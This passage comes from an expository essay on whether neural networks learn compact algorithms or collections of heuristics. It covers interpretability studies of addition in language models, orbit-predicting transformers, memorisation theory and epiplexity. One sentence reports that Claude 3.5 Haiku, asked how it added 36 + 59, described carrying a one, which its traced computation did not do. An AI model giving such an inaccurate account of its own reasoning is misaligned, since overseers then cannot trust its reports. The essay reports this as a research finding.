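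Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about nearly the same models. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

Inside each model, they found that a number $a$ is well described by nine quantities: $a$ itself, and the pair

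$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}$$

for each of the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair is a position on a dial. The dial with period 10 gives the last digit and the one with period 2 gives odd or even. A dial combined with a straight line makes a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they replaced its internal activity for one number with the fitted helix for another. This raised the logit of the new correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's actual activity for that other number. A polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. They then traced the calculation through the network and found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices together. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits.

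Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the network combines the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$, but they suspect it uses the trigonometric identities from modular addition. Formulas based on the helix reproduced the inputs to the most important neurons well enough to retain about 75% of the network's performance. The helix for $a+b$ explained less of Llama's behaviour, and they think Llama likely uses modified algorithms.

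The dials help explain GPT-J's mistakes. More than 70% of its wrong numbers were off by exactly 10. Suppose each dial adds to a candidate's score, with equal weight, the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the true sum on that dial. The right answer then scores 4. A candidate that is off by 1 scores about 1.1, but one that is off by 10 scores 3.8, because only the slowest dial gives it a different reading from the right answer. Real logits are messier, but they show the same strong period of 10.

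### Following 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced individual sums through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for its feed-forward layers, made of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern. They used this to work out which features influence which, then checked important links by changing features in the original model.

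The model computes 36 + 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activating one for "ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give 95.

No step in this account involves carrying a one. The rough path gives the tens digit, and the combination gives the exact answer as long as the rough estimate is off by less than 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, its output described the school method, including the carried one.

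A measurement by Kantamneni and Tegmark suggests why the two paths work well together. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation, but adding two numbers' positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100. This fit leaves a typical error of about 1.6 per number, or 2.2 for a sum. If the errors follow a bell curve, the estimate is within half a unit of the true sum about 18% of the time, and within 5 units about 97% of the time. The line is therefore accurate enough to choose between 85 and 95, though far too imprecise to add with.

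Learning either path alone also lowers the loss. There are 199 possible sums, so if they were all equally likely, guessing would give a cross-entropy of 5.3. Knowing only the last digit leaves about 20 candidates and lowers it to 3.0. Knowing only which range of ten the sum falls in lowers it to 2.3, and knowing both lowers it to zero. A network can therefore learn the paths in either order and improve at each step, as Vaintrob and Panickssery's account of a greedy search requires.

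Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 plus 9 was also active outside ordinary sums. One case was a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year, 1995. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1959 + 36. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The model thus uses a shared component to add last digits instead of a separate rule for each context.

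This evidence is detailed but covers only a few examples, so we can't infer from it how much of the model's arithmetic works this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the cases they present are successes.

### One mechanism or three?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work on arithmetic into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp. Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same things in different terms. Nikankin and colleagues list a neuron that responds when the first number is even as a heuristic, but that neuron also reads the dial with period 2. Similarly, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 reads the dial with period 10. Lindsey and colleagues' two paths correspond roughly to the slow and fast parts of the helix.

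The remaining disagreement is about the middle step, where the network combines the last digits. It may use a trigonometric identity, which handles all 100 pairs of digits with one operation, or it may use features such as "6 plus 9", which amount to a memorised table like the one schoolchildren learn. Both accounts can be right, because the evidence for the table comes from Haiku and the evidence for the trigonometric method comes from other models. In either case, the last-digit component covers every input and is short to describe.

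The accounts also differ in scope. Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations and found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied mainly addition, and their helix was a poorer description for tasks such as whole-number division. The case for a single procedure is therefore strongest for adding small numbers and weaker for arithmetic as a whole.

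For addition, the evidence best fits a fairly short procedure made of heuristics. Each heuristic is approximate or incomplete alone, but together they give Llama 3.1 the right answer on 98% of two-digit sums. GPT-J seems to have the same kind of heuristics but gets a fifth of the sums wrong, so having them doesn't guarantee a reliable algorithm. The conclusion also depends on how the models read numbers. They treat a number such as 226 as one token, which hides the separate digits needed for the digit-by-digit method taught in school. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read single digits might work differently.

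More recent work strengthens the case for a shared procedure. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds to hours, days and months. The model first computes an ordinary base-10 sum, using periodic features like those in the helix, and then converts the result to the right hour, day or month. To find the month five months after October, it would compute 10 + 5 = 15 and then convert 15 to March. The same sum serves all three tasks, although the model could have learned a separate circular addition for each, as small networks do for modular addition. The paper isolated 28 neurons involved in this mechanism but makes no claim about other models.

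### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion gives a cleaner comparison, because the researchers control all of the training data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next positions, making 25 passes through 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

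They then tested whether the transformer had learned Newton's law, under which the force between a sun and a planet is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A model that already computes forces should need little further training to report them. They trained the transformer on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its other force predictions were poor. In a larger test, they trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions in each of five samples. They got five different formulas, all wrong. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

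Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had piecemeal heuristics. The transformer clearly failed, but the five formulas are weak evidence of five separate rules inside the network, because a search for formulas will return a strange one for any set of bad predictions. The test is also harsh in one respect, because the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, and the transformer had little information about that mass. It saw only positions, and a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. The lack of information about mass doesn't explain why the transformer missed the effect of distance.

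Another of their experiments suggests that such models instead learn just enough to predict the next step. The researchers trained models to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then trained them further to reproduce the board. The models' boards were often wrong but allowed the same next moves as the true ones. Training a model to predict legal moves rewards it only for distinctions that affect which moves are legal.

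### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its inputs. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for distant bins, so the network has to learn from data which positions are close together. In the trained transformer, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token accounted for only 86% of the variation. Without an accurate map of positions, a network can't work out distances or the forces that depend on them.

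In a simpler problem with one coordinate, this map improved with more data and worsened with more bins. The fitted formula implies that if the number of bins doubles, the map needs about 2.2 times as much data to stay equally good.

Liu and colleagues removed the problem by giving the network continuous coordinates. Small errors then built up from step to step and could send the planet into its sun, so they trained the network to tolerate errors by adding random noise to the input positions. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

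Newton's law still did not appear until they also restricted how many past positions the network could see. They tested which quantities a linear readout could recover from its internal activity, using the share of variation explained:

| Past positions visible | Forces | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton. With two, it has too little information for that and has to use something closer to Newton's law. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the law gives

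$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{\lVert \mathbf r_t\rVert^3}$$

where $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $M$ is the mass of the sun. Two positions are enough, but the formula is sensitive to noise. Leaving out the force term, independent errors in the two positions combine to an error $\sqrt{2^2+1^2} \approx 2.2$ times as large as either. A curve fitted to 100 points averages much of the noise away. Networks that saw more positions did in fact predict orbits more accurately.

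So in this experiment gradient descent found the solution with the lower loss, which was the ellipse. Liu and colleagues' comparison of this curve fitting to memorising the training distribution seems too harsh, because an ellipse is very compact. It takes only a few numbers to describe and covers every orbit in their data. Newton's law would still apply if a second planet pulled the first off its path, whereas the ellipse would fail, but that advantage would not have lowered the loss on the training data.

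The follow-up doesn't fully overturn Vafa and colleagues' result. Its main simulations contain one planet, a fixed sun of constant mass and one time interval, so the force depends only on position. Its evidence that the network learned Newton's law is that a linear readout can recover forces from the network, which is a weaker test than checking whether the network uses them on a new task. Liu and colleagues also had to know which quantities to look for.

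### What differs from modular addition?

The small networks that learned the trigonometric algorithm differ from language models in several ways at once. The orbit transformer helps separate these differences because it shares some features with each.

| | Modular-addition network | Language model doing sums | Vafa and colleagues' transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training spent on the task | all | small | all |
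| Other skills in the same weights | none | very many | none |
| Passes through the data | 10,000 or more | usually one | 25 |
| Answer required | one of 113 symbols | the exact number | position to about 0.014 of the Earth–Sun distance |

The orbit transformer trained only on orbits and still failed the force test, so neither rare exposure nor competition from other skills can explain its failure. Either factor could still matter for arithmetic in language models. The language model studies analyzed existing models, and none varied how often sums appeared in the training data. A direct test would train otherwise identical language models on different amounts of arithmetic and compare their circuits.

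In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small transformer learned modular addition both with plain numbers and with variables whose values it had to look up. Its activity just before the final feed-forward layer was similar whenever the underlying sum was the same, which suggests that it used one adding circuit for both tasks. Llama similarly uses ordinary addition for months and hours. Learning a second skill that needs addition may therefore encourage a network to share its adding circuit. These results are little evidence about the many unrelated skills that compete with addition for a language model's weights.

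Researchers have varied how often training data repeats in other tasks, but not in these studies of arithmetic circuits. The orbit transformer trained for 25 passes over its data, far fewer than the small networks needed to grok, though each pass contained vastly more data. Pythia's training history shows no late stage in which heuristics are replaced, like the cleanup in modular addition. But Pythia differs from the small networks in every row of the table, so comparing them can't show why.

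Liu and colleagues provide direct evidence that the form and precision of the answer matter. They changed the coordinates, the noise and the number of visible positions, and each change affected what the network learned or how well it predicted. But a network can still learn an exact algorithm when its output is continuous, such as an image, if each sum has one correct answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to add numbers represented as images. The generator grokked, and in the simplest version, where each number had a single image, the paper found the same trigonometric identities inside the network.

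The arithmetic also differs. In ordinary addition, the last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their sum, so a network can learn that part perfectly and ignore the rest. In addition modulo 113, any rule for part of the answer can only be approximate. Subtracting 113 when the sum wraps around changes the last digit, and because 113 is prime, no other way of grouping the numbers gives a smaller addition table that always works. Training small networks on addition modulo 100, where the last digit does follow an exact rule, would show whether they then learn separate parts like those in Haiku.

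## Do natural tasks have a compact algorithm to find?

Researchers study addition and planetary orbits partly because both have short rules. Nobody knows of a short rule for most of what networks learn, such as recognising animals or continuing a news article. A network that learns thousands of special cases for such a task may have missed a compact algorithm, or it may have found something close to the shortest correct description.

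### One rule and a list of exceptions

English past tenses have a rule and many exceptions. Most verbs add "-ed", but "go" becomes "went" and "bring" becomes "brought". Suppose a dictionary has 5,000 verbs, 200 of them irregular, and spelling out one past tense takes 20 bits. Listing every past tense takes 100,000 bits. Stating the rule and its exceptions takes 5,700 bits, if the rule takes 500, identifying the 200 irregular verbs takes about 1,200, and spelling out their past tenses takes 4,000. With these invented numbers, the rule covers 96% of the verbs but makes up only 9% of the description.

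Some of the exceptions follow smaller patterns, as in "sing" and "sang" or "ring" and "rang". If such a pattern takes 30 bits to state and saves 15 bits on each of eight verbs, it shortens the description by 90 bits. The pattern is still only a heuristic, since it would turn "bring" into "brang". So the shortest description of English past tenses probably contains a general rule, several heuristics and a list of the remaining exceptions.

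Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate the structured part of data from the incidental part. Describe the data $x$ in two steps, first by giving a set $S$ of possibilities that includes $x$, then by saying which member of the set it is. His structure function is the smallest number of bits left for the second step when the first may use at most $\alpha$ bits:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

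For the past tenses, if the first step uses hardly any bits, the second needs about 100,000. With about 500 bits, the first step can describe $S$ as the set of all lists in which 200 verbs break the rule, and the second step needs 5,200 bits. If the exceptions have no further pattern, each extra bit used to describe $S$ saves only one bit in the second step. The structured part is the description of $S$ at the point where the savings drop to this rate.

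Nobody can prove that a particular dataset needs a long description of this structured part. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace this to a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. Any given formal system has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that a specific string has a Kolmogorov complexity above it. A long list of special cases could therefore always have a shorter description that nobody has found.

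Incidental details can still matter for prediction. In the example, each exception takes about 26 bits to store. If a model without the exception gives "went" a probability of 1 in 1,000 where it is the correct word, it loses about 10 bits each time the word appears, so storing the exception saves bits overall by the third occurrence. The best model therefore contains more exceptions when there is more text to predict.

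### Why a learner should store rare examples

Images have exceptions too. The class "bird" includes many species, photographed from many angles in many settings. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare. He asks what a learner should do with a singleton, a training example that is the only one from its subpopulation.

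If the subpopulation makes up about one in $n$ examples, where $n$ is the size of the training set, similar examples are likely to come up again and the label is worth storing. If it is far rarer, storing the label is almost useless. The learner can't distinguish these cases when it has seen only one example. When the distribution has a long tail, subpopulations with a frequency near $1/n$ add up to a substantial share of the data, so the learner does best to store the labels of all its singletons, though some will be useless outliers and some will have the wrong label.

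Feldman's theorem gives the cost of not doing so:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of singletons not fitted}$$

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once among $n$ examples is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once. A learner that ignores the only example from such a subpopulation risks being wrong on that share of future examples.

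Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. In this case, $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on singletons gets nine-tenths of them wrong. This raises its error by $0.17 \times 0.9 \times 0.47$, or about 7 percentage points, above the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

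Feldman counts a label as memorised if the network predicts it correctly but would probably fail without that example in the training data. This definition is broader than storing an answer that helps with nothing else. The theory assumes that what the network learns from a singleton carries over to the rest of its subpopulation, so a label memorised in this way works more like a very narrow heuristic than like an entry in a table of modular sums.

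The theory also assumes that the learner can't work out the singleton's label from the other examples. That assumption fails for modular addition, where the trigonometric algorithm gives the right answer for pairs the network has never seen. Feldman says it would hold if the true labels follow a complicated function, or if a simple model exists but is computationally hard to find. Storing singletons is the best policy in either case, so evidence that networks benefit from storing them doesn't show that natural tasks lack a compact algorithm.

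### Testing the theory on photographs

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by training thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of the training images. For each image, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. If 90% of the first group classified it correctly and 20% of the second did, its memorisation score was 0.7.

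On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points. Memorised images were therefore slightly more useful than typical ones.

Pairs of images provide more direct evidence. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and for 774 of those only one training image had such an effect. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. That drop accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy, from 76.1%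 to 73.5%. They found only 35 such pairs for handwritten digits, which vary much less than photographs.

Some of these pairs are artefacts of how people assembled the collections. The largest effects, above 40 points, almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects in unrelated photographs.

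Most memorised images had no visible benefit. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, the threshold for the pairs, and at most 6% of them appeared in a pair. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that many memorised examples from the tail don't affect any test example. But the 6% understates how many are useful, because the test set may not contain any similar images. A subpopulation that makes up one image in 50,000 has only an 18% chance of appearing in a test set of 10,000.

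*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites research on language as support for it. But the survey also warns that memorizing labels can do harm when many are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

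### The case for reusable rules

Furman's essay on program synthesis makes the opposing case, that the world runs on rules which apply again and again. One of his main arguments is about how many parameters a network would need if it didn't. To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of $d$ inputs with error $\varepsilon$, a learner needs at least on the order of

$$\varepsilon^{-d/r}$$

parameters, where $r$ measures how smooth the function is. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $r = 2$, that is 100,000 parameters for 10 inputs and $10^{50}$ for 100 inputs. This explosion is called the curse of dimensionality. A photograph can have a million pixels, yet networks of practical size recognise what it shows, so the functions they learn must be far from arbitrary.

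Furman suggests that these functions are compositional, meaning they consist of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Suppose a function combines 100 inputs two at a time, then combines the results two at a time, and so on. It has 99 pieces, and by the same formula each needs about $0.1^{-2/2} = 10$ parameters. The whole function needs about 1,000 parameters instead of $10^{50}$, ignoring constant factors and the errors that build up from piece to piece.

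This is a strong argument that natural tasks have structure, but a weaker one that they have a compact algorithm. Furman grants that the structure could in principle be something other than composition. The 99 pieces might also all be different, and then the description would have to include every one. The description is short only if the function reuses the same few pieces many times. Heuristics that each depend on a few inputs would also avoid the curse of dimensionality.

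Data with a long tail of rare cases can still follow a short rule. Most sums of two six-digit numbers have probably never appeared in any text, yet one procedure covers them all, and a network that has learned it doesn't need to store rare sums. But short laws of nature don't give every task a short algorithm. "Went" was originally the past tense of "wend", and English speakers came to use it for "go". A program that derived this from the laws of physics would need an enormous description of the starting conditions and far more computation than any network has, whereas storing the word takes much less memory and computation.

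### Short programs that take too long to run

Even when a short program exists, a network may be unable to run it. Musat's theorem linking small weights to short programs assumes a network that loops, but a transformer with 50 layers can't simply run a 1,000-step loop in a single pass if each step depends on the one before.

Some loops have a faster equivalent. Adding 1,000 numbers one by one takes 999 steps, but adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on, takes only ten steps if all the additions in each round happen at once. Computer scientists conjecture, but haven't proved, that other problems have no such shortcut. For those, a network of fixed depth has to approximate the answer.

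Finzi and colleagues define a measure of structure that takes the learner's limits into account. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, take the program $P^*$ that minimises the description length of the data $X$,

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can extract. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, which looks random to that learner.

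They illustrate the difference with elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a rule that updates every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify any rule. The researchers trained transformers to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 updates:

| Rule | Apparent randomness | Structure learned |
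|---|---|---|
| 15 | little | little |
| 30 | maximal | none |
| 54 | moderate | a lot |

All three rules have equally short descriptions, so Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes them. A learner with limited computation finds only noise in rule 30's output, even though the generator is tiny. Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for the pseudorandom generators used in cryptography: any learner restricted to a practical amount of time can find almost no structure in their output.

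Rule 54 produces recognisable shapes that move along the row and collide. A learner that lacks the compute for all 48 updates can still predict a good deal by learning the shapes and what happens when they meet. This takes a longer program than the eight-bit rule, but it runs faster. A large collection of special cases is therefore the best description available to this learner.

Predicting data can also require more than generating it. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a murder mystery, whose writer can choose the culprit and then invent the clues, while a reader has to infer the culprit from the clues. In one of their experiments, a table of probabilities generated sequences of eight symbols, and the transformer was given only part of the table. It learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence, a step the generator didn't need. So even when a short program generates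 the data, the shortest practical predictor may be long.

### What writing out the steps changes

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit on depth. Finzi and colleagues tested this on rule 54, using one kind of transformer that predicted the final row directly and another that produced the intermediate rows first. With little compute, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as compute increased. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step model suddenly gave the shorter one, and epiplexity dropped sharply.

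They think the step-by-step model had probably learned the short rule and was applying it repeatedly. They inferred this from the description lengths rather than from the network's weights. They consider the case unusual and expect that with natural data, more computation will usually reveal more structure to learn, not less.

Small errors also matter more in step-by-step reasoning. A heuristic that is right 99% of the time is nearly as good as an exact rule when the model uses it once. If an answer depends on 100 such steps and the errors are independent, all the steps are right only 37% of the time. Training that rewards correct final answers to long problems should therefore favour exact procedures more strongly than training on single steps does.

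Ordinary text gives a weaker incentive, because writers often leave out their working. A model that has to predict the result of a sum straight after the equals sign can't write out the carrying first. The same model could therefore use heuristics like Llama's when it must answer immediately and an exact procedure when it writes out its steps.

### A shared core with a long tail

A network might combine a general algorithm for most inputs with a large store of memorised exceptions. Both parts would help on new inputs. For instance, a model that has memorised "went" can use its general knowledge of grammar to place the word in sentences it has never seen. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine what it has memorised from rare examples to handle cases outside its training data.

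The results on photographs are compatible with this account. Almost a third of the ImageNet training images had substantial memorisation scores, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points, so most of the accuracy came from what the remaining images had in common. What the model learned from those common features could still be a set of broad heuristics rather than a compact algorithm, because either would survive the loss of individual examples.

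The amount of structure in text seems to keep growing with the amount of text, which suggests a long tail. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. If the part of the loss that depends on data falls as $(D/D_0)^{-\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $D_0$ and $\beta$ are constants, then with unlimited computation the estimate for a dataset of $D$ tokens is

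$$S = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,D^{1-\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, ten times as much text contains about five times as much structure. If the model could learn a single compact algorithm that explained all the text, the estimate would level off once it had done so. But the formula assumes that the power law continues indefinitely, and it counts a bit of general machinery the same as a bit of stored detail.

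To find the proportions, researchers would need to measure what share of inputs the core covers and what share of the network it takes up. In the past-tense example, those figures were 96% and 9%. Researchers could estimate coverage by removing whole groups of related examples from the training data, retraining, and testing the model on the missing groups. A model that has learned the general rule should still produce "walked" if that word never appeared in training, but it should fail to produce "went" if that word was also missing.

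Such a test would have to remove every example of a group, because Feldman and Zhang's method of leaving out random images can't detect a heuristic that many similar examples support. Even then, the test would not show whether one procedure or several overlapping heuristics handled the missing group. To find out, researchers would have to disable parts of the network and record how many kinds of input each part affects. The share of the network's description taken up by parts that affect many kinds of input would then indicate the size of the core.

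Epiplexity could give the total number of bits to divide between core and tail, but the estimates are rough. The loss-curve method typically gives a figure several times larger than that from a more rigorous method, in which one network learns from another's outputs. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method provides a signal that takes little compute to get from each batch of training data, so researchers can't readily use epiplexity to steer a network towards more shared structure while it trains.
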